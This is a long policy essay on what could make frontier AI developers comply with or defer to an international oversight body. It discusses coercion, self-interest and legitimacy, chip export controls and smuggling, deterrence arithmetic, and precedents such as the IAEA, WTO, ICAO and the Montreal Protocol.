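# What would make frontier AI developers defer to an international oversight body

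## What an oversight body would ask of developers and states

An international oversight body for frontier AI would set rules for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, check whether they comply, and respond when they do not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known of these frontier developers. No such body exists, and no international official has the right to enter a frontier developer's data center, see its safety test results or order it to hold back a model.

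In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked the members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution to oversee frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland published their statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The institution would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability, but nothing in the text would give it the power to stop anyone. Neither the United States nor China had signed when the statement came out, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

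### The powers on offer

Much of the vocabulary for these proposals dates from 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, listed the jobs that an international institution might do. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the paper. Some of the jobs were scientific, such as safety research or building expert consensus. The others were governance tasks: writing safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance through audits and licenses, and controlling the inputs to AI, especially computing power. Of the four institutions the paper sketched, only the "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would have overseen anyone, and the paper said only that it might "possibly" monitor compliance.

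In the mildest form of monitoring that Ho and colleagues describe, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter body would review whether each country's regulator does its job. The strictest would find large data centers and send inspectors into them, roughly as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Ho and colleagues expected each step to make agreement harder to reach.

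*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out more clearly what a developer would face. Belfield would begin scrutiny when training a model takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Computation is a crude measure, but a regulator can know the size of a training run in advance, whereas even the developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

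A company planning a training run above the threshold would first notify its government. Later versions of the regime would also require a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those filed by nuclear plant operators. The regulator could then refuse permission. During training, the largest data centers would send auditors usage reports. Under one scheme, the auditor would also send cryptographic challenges to chips at random, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. After training, the model would go through what Belfield calls release gate regulation. Independent testers would examine it, and if the results were poor, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before public release. The regulator could therefore order a delay either before training starts or before the model is released.

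National regulators would hold these powers in Belfield's plan. An International AI Agency would write the common standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and perhaps eventually send its own auditors.

Some proposals go much further. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes banning any training run above a set size. States would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centers, track chip production so that new chips go nowhere else, and restrict research that could make the limit useless, such as work on spreading one training run across many sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists what governments would have to do beforehand. Much of this is finding out where the chips are and getting countries with sizable AI industries to share the locations of their big data centers.

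OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and a shared way to report incidents. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each capability threshold before continuing, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing.

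The stricter powers also depend on technologies that do not yet work well enough for a regulator to rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and lists the technologies they assume will be available: chips that meter their own use, cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, and verification that does not expose trade secrets.

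### From treaty to company

Suppose the body decides that a company must hold a model back for six months. In most designs, it cannot order the company directly, because a treaty binds states rather than companies. The decision goes to the host state, whose law governs the developer. That state needs a statute that lets one of its regulators issue such an order. The regulator then issues it, the courts uphold it if the company sues, and the company holds the model back.

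A state is free not to join, and if it stays out, the body has no authority over the developers inside it, however many other countries have signed. Ho and colleagues write that governments might refuse a strict agreement because they fear that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will pass state secrets to an adversary.

A state may also join and then fail to turn its promise into law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals who had not been told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that neither the ruling nor the president's directive bound those courts without legislation from Congress, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. Without an implementing statute, a delay order under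 an AI treaty could likewise lack force in domestic law. Even with a statute, a government that regards its developers as a national asset has a reason to enforce it leniently.

A company can also evade oversight by hiding a training run, renting computing power abroad or splitting the work so that each part falls under the threshold. Smugglers already evade national law. US export controls forbid the sale of certain advanced chips to China, yet one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025, before the Justice Department broke it up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts the case.

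Information has to travel up the same chain. The body that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would certify jurisdictions, so it would mainly have information about each national regulator. Belfield's agency would examine firms and facilities directly, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

A few designs would put pressure on companies without going through the host state. One would restrict the chip supply so that a developer that refuses oversight cannot get the chips for a frontier training run, and a country without a certified regime cannot import them. The idea is attractive because only a handful of firms make the critical equipment and components. However, those firms are subject to the governments of the countries they operate in, so the scheme would depend on those governments instead of the developer's host state.

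Developers can regulate themselves without a treaty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a standards body modeled on the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Brokers obey their self-regulator largely because federal law requires most of them to belong to it before they can deal with the public. Without a similar law, AI companies could resign from a body they had set up themselves.

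### Compliance, deference and effectiveness

Compliance means conduct that matches a rule, whatever the reason. Deference means following a body's decision because the body made it, even where one would have decided otherwise. A rule is effective if it reduces the danger it was written to address.

A developer might receive the six-month delay order just after postponing the launch because it lacks the chips to serve the customers it expects. It complies with the order but does not defer, and the order has no effect, because the developer would have waited anyway. If the chips arrive three months early and the developer keeps waiting because of the order, it defers. Whether the order is also effective depends on what happens in those months, for instance whether engineers repair the fault that worried the testers.

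"OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI" reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the company described the pause as costly. No outside body ordered it. If an oversight body had issued a pause order that same day, its compliance statistics would have counted the pause as a success, even though the order did not cause it.

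Full compliance can also leave the danger in place, because most proposals regulate large training runs. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten well-chosen examples, for less than 20 cents. Other people could do the same to models already in circulation even if every frontier developer respected a limit of 10^26 operations.

### Three reasons to obey

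A company may defer to an oversight body for different reasons. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd argues that an actor might obey a rule because it fears punishment (coercion), because it sees the rule as serving its own interest (self-interest), or because it feels that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). Hurd expects these reasons to be mixed in practice.

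Coercion rests on unequal power. The weaker party obeys out of fear and cares about a rule's content only to know what will be punished. Where compliance depends mainly on coercion, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. Hurd has physical force in mind, so applying the term to developers, who would instead face fines, seizure of chips or prosecution, stretches it somewhat.

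An actor follows a rule out of self-interest when it has weighed its options and found that compliance benefits it most. The regulator must then arrange incentives so that this stays true, because the actor will remain loyal only as long as it benefits.

A company can expect to profit from breaking a rule when its gain (B) is greater than the probability of punishment (p) multiplied by the cost of that punishment (S). If an early launch is worth $1 billion and the fine is $4 billion, a 20 percent chance of punishment makes the expected cost $800 million, and the company launches. At 30 percent, the expected cost is $1.2 billion, and the company waits.

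Coercion and self-interest both work through an actor's calculation of its options, so Hurd distinguishes them by how the actor ends up. Coercion leaves it worse off than it was before, even if giving in was the sensible choice, while self-interest leaves it better off than any other available option would have, even if someone else has removed some of the options. A regulator that seizes a developer's chips until it obeys is coercing it, whereas one that offers scarce additional chips to developers that accept inspection is appealing to self-interest. Belfield's chip rule has elements of both, because a company that could previously buy chips freely would now have to accept inspection to keep buying. Joining may well be its best remaining option, which makes the choice self-interested in Hurd's terms, but the company has still lost the ability to buy chips without inspection.

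Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. An actor can hold this belief even if the rule is unjust. The belief may come from the rule's content or from the procedure or source that produced it. An oversight body would particularly need belief based on procedure or source, so that a developer who thought the six-month delay was a mistake could still accept the body's right to order it.

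Self-interest and legitimacy are harder to tell apart, because actors pursue their interests in both cases. A self-interested actor, in Hurd's strict sense, values no rule for its own sake and reassesses every rule as the payoffs change. An actor that accepts a rule as legitimate pursues its goals within the rule, obeys out of habit, and needs special thought only to disobey. Hurd therefore rejects a popular test, which looks for actors that obey against their own interests. An actor that has absorbed the rule has changed its idea of what those interests are, so it feels no conflict.

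Hurd, writing about states, admits that it is contentious to treat a state as a single actor capable of such beliefs. The same problem arises with companies, where a safety researcher may obey an order out of conviction while the finance department obeys it to avoid a fine.

### Three institutions for comparison

Since nobody can observe these motives at work in a body that does not exist, the evidence has to come from older institutions.

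The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nuclear material is not used for weapons. States that have signed safeguards agreements with it must accept its inspections. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA can withdraw assistance and report the breach to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose economic sanctions.

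*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects critics' objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology: AI is general-purpose, it is digital and hard to detect, companies and other non-state actors do much of the development, experts dispute the risks, and the field changes quickly. Belfield replies that training, at least, is physical, and expects that by 2030 the largest run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a very large nuclear plant produces. This is a good answer for training runs, but it doesn't help with finished models, which anyone holding a copy can duplicate.

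The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between its member governments. When a member loses a case and keeps the offending measure, the WTO can authorize the winner to retaliate, usually with tariffs. Its appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and now has no judges, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. The WTO's record helps show whether powerful states accept judgments against them. But the WTO responds to complaints about government policy, often takes years to do so, and does not inspect companies. Its remedy is also designed for lost trade, and a tariff would do little about a dangerous model already in use.

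The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well states oversee their airlines. The standards bind states, though a state may give notice that its own rules differ, and they reach airlines through national law. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but it can publish a serious safety concern about a country, and other states can then close their airspace to that country's airlines. Ho and colleagues suggest applying similar pressure by restricting imports of AI from uncertified countries. But an airline flying abroad has to land at a foreign airport, whereas an AI developer can serve foreign customers over the internet or earn most of its revenue at home. ICAO's founding treaty also excludes military aircraft. An AI regime could not exclude military use as easily, because the same model can serve both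 civilian and military customers.

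## The case for coercion

Advocates of coercion argue that breaking a limit on frontier AI could be worth far more than evading an ordinary reporting rule. A company or country that secretly builds a far more powerful AI than anyone else might gain a lead that its rivals never close, and they might discover the breach too late to do anything about it. Advocates accept that developers sometimes obey out of self-interest or conviction, but doubt that either motive would survive such a large temptation. They conclude that a limit will hold only if breaking it brings a punishment that nobody would risk.

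Hurd traces the argument to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a ruler would live in constant fear of one another. To escape that fear, they give a sovereign almost all their powers of self-defense and revenge. This disarms them relative to each other and gives the sovereign enough power to enforce its rules. Although Hobbes's citizens consent to this, Hurd counts it as coercion because they join and obey out of fear, and owe obedience only while the sovereign keeps its overwhelming strength. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin thought enforcement was the essence of law. On his account, subjects may also believe that they ought to obey, but a legal system doesn't depend on that belief. By that standard, the institution that 21 countries asked the UN to explore would issue advice rather than law.

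No sovereign has authority over the United States and China, so anyone applying Hobbes to AI has to explain where the force would come from. Some recent proposals have rival states threaten each other directly, while others have the strongest states write punishments into a treaty.

### Proposals built on threats

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and so continue itself. They write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

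Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. When a state sees a rival approaching a decisive lead, or about to lose control of its AI, it disables the rival's project. It would begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, first with hackers and eventually with missiles. A government that foresees this has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, since nobody can defend a data center above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and a rival could sabotage the site in the meantime.

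The threat to data centers could help create an oversight body, although none gives orders in this scheme. A state that fears for its data centers has a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that a site only runs chatbots for customers.

Sabotage is a risky and imprecise way to enforce rules, though. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain. The paper also finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff they propose to last for decades either. A bigger problem for an oversight body is that most breaches are small. No government would cut the power to a foreign data center because a developer filed its safety tests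 late or released a model a month early.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a longer scale of penalties. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Except in emergencies, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb it, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's researchers cite sanctions and attacks on Iran and Iraq as precedents. They spell out the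 penalties because they regard deterrence as "core" to the agreement. Each government would also have to punish researchers at home who did banned work.

### When punishment deters

How much punishment would such a regime need? The earlier comparison of a company's gain with its expected fine left out the cost of following a rule and the chance that inspectors punish the innocent. Let C be the cost of following the rule, G the extra gain from secretly breaking it, and S the penalty. A cheat faces the penalty with probability p_c, and an honest member faces it with probability p_h. Both receive V, whatever membership is worth. Their expected payoffs are:

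Honest member: V − C − p_h × S

Cheat: V + G − p_c × S

Honesty pays better when the honest member's payoff is higher. V drops out, and the rest rearranges to:

(p_c − p_h) × S > G + C

The right-hand side is the total incentive to cheat, because a developer that cheats gains G and also saves C. On the left, the penalty is multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. If inspectors punish honest and dishonest developers equally often, that difference is zero, and even a very large fine deters nobody.

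Suppose that cheating would bring a developer $3 billion, following the rule costs $2 billion, the penalty is $20 billion, and inspectors wrongly punish 5 percent of honest developers. Cheating is then worth $5 billion to the developer before penalties. If inspectors catch and punish half of all cheats, cheating raises the developer's expected penalty by (0.50 − 0.05) × $20 billion = $9 billion, so it follows the rule. If they punish only a quarter, the increase is $4 billion, and the developer cheats. The break-even rate is 30 percent. A regulator that can punish only 25 percent of cheats could instead raise the penalty above $25 billion, but an honest developer's expected loss from mistakes would then grow from $1 billion to more than $1.25 billion, which gives it a reason to stay out of the regime. Eliminating mistakes while keeping the $20 billion penalty would only make the expected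 penalty equal to the $5 billion gain from cheating.

The penalty needed to deter cheating is much larger when a breach could bring a decisive advantage. If the gain is $100 billion and half of all cheats are punished, the penalty has to exceed about $227 billion. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so fines fail in the cases that most worry supporters of coercion. Seizure and sabotage work better because they also take away the gain. If every cheat that inspectors catch also loses the model before profiting from it, the required penalty falls to about $116 billion. That depends on catching the cheat early, which makes a five-day deadline for explanations more sensible.

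Between rival states, C can be as hard to contain as G. A government that respects a limit also risks losing to a rival that secretly ignores it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Tariffs would do little to sway a government willing to take that risk.

### Who could punish a developer

Most of the penalties that would hurt a company belong to its own government. A regulator in the host state can fine it or withdraw its license to train or release models. Prosecutors can charge its executives, which may deter people who would treat a fine as a business expense. Export law already works this way. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China, a case described by Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed,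 and export controls?*

A developer also depends on suppliers, whose governments can order chipmakers to stop shipments and cloud companies to close accounts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcement to tax collection. Licensing can block a forbidden training run before it starts, as an employer withholds tax from wages, while fines on data centers and the seizure of illicit chips come afterwards, like a bill for unpaid tax. Blocking a run works even on a developer that no fine would deter.

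If a host state protects its developers, outsiders can impose economic sanctions on the state, but the oversight body would probably not make that decision. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that in the nuclear case, the Security Council decides whether to use sanctions or force. The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, both hold a veto there. Under MIRI's draft, the council acts by consensus, so either country could also block sanctions against itself, and even a surprise inspection of one of its data centers.

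Great powers have refused inspections before and faced few consequences. Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and, in February 2023, suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited both countries' arsenals. Wasil and colleagues write that the United States responded by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

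Supporters of coercion can reply that a veto blocks only the council's actions. MIRI's draft lets any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project act alone, subject to later review, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does not require a council. This is a fair answer to whether anyone can punish a great power, but the punishment would come from individual states rather than the oversight body. An American developer that held back for fear of a Chinese cyberattack would be deferring to Beijing. The body's own threats would be much more believable against a third country, because Washington and Beijing might agree to punish it.

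### Chip supply as leverage

Cutting off a developer's chips can work even when its host state protects it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses, inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer had declared them, and anyone who diverted them could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on further shipments. The chips could also report their own location and shut down if they weren't regularly reauthorized. The United States has applied a simpler version to China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips.

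The controls seem to have had a real effect. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* by the research group Epoch AI. But that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

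Trade records are also consistent with chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

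Whether this counts as failure depends on what the controls are for. The smuggled chips make up only about 3 percent of the world's stock, so most of the world's AI computing power stayed out of Chinese hands. But they roughly match what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. They may not be enough for a frontier project while they are scattered among many buyers, but a government that gathered them in one place could probably run one. An oversight body might therefore be able to slow a country down by limiting its chip supply, but it would need far tighter control to stop a single determined developer.

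For its estimate, Epoch AI assumed that 25 percent of smuggling is detected, the middle value in a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Detection doesn't always lead to punishment, but even so, 25 percent is the rate at which the deterrence condition failed in the example above. A giant training run should be easier to detect than a crate of servers because it needs so much power. Size has already made some smuggling cases look suspicious. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Grunewald says would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country with only a few hundred.

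Chinese developers also got around the controls by renting chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a license for chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, and for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Sellers still need no license to supply Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, according to McGuire (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). The United States took four years to close the rental route, and an international body that needed its members' consent for every change would probably take longer.

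All of this evidence comes from export controls that China opposes. Reselling controlled chips is legal there, so smugglers only have to evade the authorities elsewhere. If China joined an AI agreement and policed its own market, there would be less smuggling than the record suggests. The record is a better guide to what would happen if a large country refused to join. Chip denial has almost no force against the United States, since Nvidia is American and Taiwan, which makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, relies on Washington for its defense.

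Denial also costs the country that imposes it. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier US controls, before the United States restricted its sale to China in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December. Lost revenue may not be the only explanation for these reversals, but they would give a developer reason to doubt that any ban would last.

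Supporters of coercion can answer that governments will accept the burden once they see a threat to national security, and the mood in Congress partly supports them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows that both the Republican chair and the senior Democrat demanded stricter chip controls at the December hearing. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year that would strengthen the controls. But the longer the controls last, the more reason China has to make its own chips, and every chip it makes weakens the threat of withholding foreign ones.

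### What coerced developers would hide

Punishment gives people a reason to conceal information that an oversight body needs. The Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, the auditors could not find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. But when senators asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, a year after the audit how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he still did not tell them.

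An AI developer can hide more than a chip buyer can, because its engineers may be the only people who know that a model behaved dangerously in testing. To encourage them to report it, MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families.

A regulator could also reduce the penalty for developers that confess. With a $20 billion penalty and a 25 percent chance of punishment, a developer that discovers its own breach expects to lose $5 billion by keeping quiet, so it will confess only if confessing costs less than that. But a deliberate breach was also worth $5 billion in the example, so with a penalty that low a developer could cheat, confess and come out slightly ahead, unless it also had to give up the model.

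Hurd adds that coercion breeds resentment, makes people less willing to comply the next time, and works poorly for tasks that need creativity or enthusiasm. Looking for unknown dangers in a new model is such a task. Inspectors can make a company run every test on their list and hand over the results, but they can't easily make its researchers think of tests the list is missing.

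## The case for self-interest

Advocates of relying on self-interest argue that an international regime lasts if each member is better off inside it than outside. No outside power can force the United States or China to join, so membership has to benefit them enough that they choose to. Developers would also have less reason to hide things from a regime they wanted to keep.

### What members would gain

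A developer's largest benefit from deferring may be access to foreign customers. If big markets admit only AI that meets the body's rules, a developer that refuses the rules can't sell there.

Common rules would also save work. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that has to prepare five sets of documents on its safety tests because every government has its own template. With a common format, regulators in Tokyo, Canberra and Brussels could all read the same summary and decide whether the tests were good enough. Christoph expects this to appeal most to countries that import AI. Countries with their own AI industries may prefer their own rules, even at a higher cost, so the saving could be smallest in the United States and China.

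A developer would also know that the same rules bind its rivals. A company that delays a model for six months on its own may lose customers to a competitor that launches on time, but it would lose far fewer if the competitor had to meet the same standard. This benefit depends heavily on who else joins, since a leading company gains little from rules that bind only its weakest rivals.

Governments could add protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident, and a similar law could limit the damages owed by an AI developer that had followed the body's rules. But victims might not receive full compensation, and the developer would have less reason to take precautions beyond the rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would instead use liability to penalize irresponsible development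 and release.

The body could also pass on security warnings. A developer that learns how thieves tried to copy a rival's model can close the same gap in its own defenses. Companies are reluctant to tell competitors about such failures directly, so an intermediary that protects their identity could help.

An international body would give a state without frontier developers some protection from dangerous AI built elsewhere. Trager and colleagues would also let such a state ask the body to monitor the state's own companies, which should cost less than building a technical agency. Wasil and colleagues point out that existing bodies reward members with technology, as the IAEA does by supporting nuclear energy and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does by supporting peaceful uses of chemistry. Such help would matter little to the United States or China, which already have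 advanced AI. They would care more about access to foreign markets, limits on each other's projects and influence over the rules. The IAEA reserves board seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI.

### When joining pays

Many of these benefits grow as more of the industry joins. Suppose membership would be worth V to a developer if the regime covered all of the world's frontier AI capacity, and proportionally less if it covered only part. Coverage, c, is the share of that capacity that is inside the regime and that inspectors can check, so membership is worth V × c. As before, an honest member also pays C to follow the rules and loses p_h × S, on average, to mistaken penalties. It joins if what remains is more than it would earn outside:

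V × c − C − p_h × S > outside payoff

In the earlier example, following the rules cost $2 billion, and a 5 percent risk of a mistaken $20 billion penalty added an expected cost of $1 billion. If V is $10 billion and the developer would earn nothing extra by staying outside, it joins when 10c − 2 − 1 > 0, so coverage (c) must exceed 30 percent.

A regulator worried about cheating might raise the penalty to $100 billion. The expected cost of mistakes then rises to $5 billion, and coverage must pass 70 percent before an honest developer joins. Coverage must also pass 70 percent if the penalty returns to $20 billion but the developer leads the industry and could earn $4 billion by staying out, perhaps by launching models that members have to hold back. The leader is therefore the hardest to attract, although its models are the ones the body most needs to check. If the leader also faced the $100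 billion penalty, it would need coverage of more than 110 percent, so it would never join.

Heavier penalties deter cheating but discourage joining, and this conflict is worst when the stakes are high. Deterring a developer that could gain $100 billion by cheating took a penalty of about $227 billion. A 5 percent chance of suffering that penalty by mistake would cost an honest member more than $11 billion on average, which exceeds the value of membership even at full coverage. More accurate inspections help with both problems. If inspectors wrongly punished only 1 percent of honest members, a penalty of about $208 billion would deter the same developer, and an honest developer with nothing to gain by staying outside would join once coverage passed about 41 percent.

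The order in which developers join also matters. Suppose two leaders each own a third of frontier capacity and smaller developers own the rest. The smaller developers gain by joining together, because a third is just over the 30 percent coverage they need. If one leader then joined, coverage would reach only 67 percent, short of the 70 percent a leader needs. So neither leader would join alone, although both would gain by joining together. A treaty could address this by taking effect only once both leaders' host states had ratified it.

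Good benefits don't make members honest, though, because members who cheat secretly receive them too. The body could penalize cheats by expelling them. But even at full coverage, losing membership would cost only $10 billion, and inspectors would have to catch more than 55 percent of cheats for that penalty to outweigh the $5 billion gain from cheating in the first example.

### Certifying countries

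Trager and colleagues propose using trade to make membership valuable. Governments would first agree on minimum standards and set up national regulators to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centers. A data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed AI company.

An International AI Organization would then audit each country and certify it if it had written the standards into law and its regulator could enforce them. In countries with advanced AI industries, the national regulator would deal with the companies, so international staff would have fewer opportunities to learn trade secrets.

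Certified countries would next refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to them. A developer in an uncertified country would lose customers and perhaps suppliers, and so have a reason to lobby its own government to meet the standards. Shipping already works somewhat like this. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short.

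In the strictest version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort that each government would rather leave to another. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to organize to avoid them. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that treaties tied to trade are more likely than others to achieve their aims.

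For a country that already sells AI abroad, the plan is partly a threat to take away market access it already has. That threat is weakest against the largest AI exporter, the United States. Companies around the world rely on American models, so a government that banned them would hurt its own economy, and Washington could respond by withholding chips. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

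### Why treaties have to enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett's work helps explain why a regime might need to be tied to trade. Barrett argues that because states can stay out of a treaty or leave it, the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its own terms must give them a reason to stay. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the usual test, which is that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining.

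Treaties on shared problems often fail to attract enough members because outsiders benefit without contributing. When a country's neighbors cut their pollution, it gets cleaner air whether or not it cuts its own. Barrett (1994) found in two mathematical models that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998) concludes that the difficulty lies in deterring these free riders, rather than in making members comply.

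Free riding would make an AI regime harder to build as well. When members hold back their models, a developer that stays out can take their customers, so the payoff from staying out also grows with coverage (c). If that payoff is $6 billion × c, the joining threshold in the first example rises from 30 to 75 percent, and if it is $7 billion × c, the developer never joins.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to get countries to join, comply and change their behavior substantially. Solving one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Russia joined after receiving more emission rights than it needed, and Canada ratified but was 30 percent above its target in 2005. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus another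 30 percent of it, in the next period. But the next limit needed that country's consent, so it could insist on a generous one and escape the penalty. An AI developer whose government had to approve each new limit could escape penalties in the same way.

Trade helps because members can shut an outsider out of a market, but they can't shut it out of cleaner air. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a public good such as cleaner air produces, at best, a coordination game. Each country wants to join if enough others do, so everyone may join or nobody may. Coordination is easier for AI than for climate change because two countries host most frontier developers, and an agreement between them would cover most of the industry.

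### CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

Barrett's main example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted and later phased out CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the protocol with halting 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

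DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for about a decade before supporting international limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain what the company stood to gain. In the 1970s, American consumers and regulators had turned against CFCs in spray cans, but European governments had not followed. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result, and spare factory capacity then kept their prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. After scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, stricter American rules looked likely. If those rules had again applied only in the United States, DuPont could have lost more business to foreign competitors.

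DuPont also stood to profit from selling CFC substitutes. Its scientists had identified some in the late 1970s, but the company had stopped funding the research because customers wouldn't pay for them while CFCs were available. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs. International limits on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes and replace a barely profitable business with one that had higher margins and fewer competitors, though DuPont would have to invest hundreds of millions of dollars of capital.

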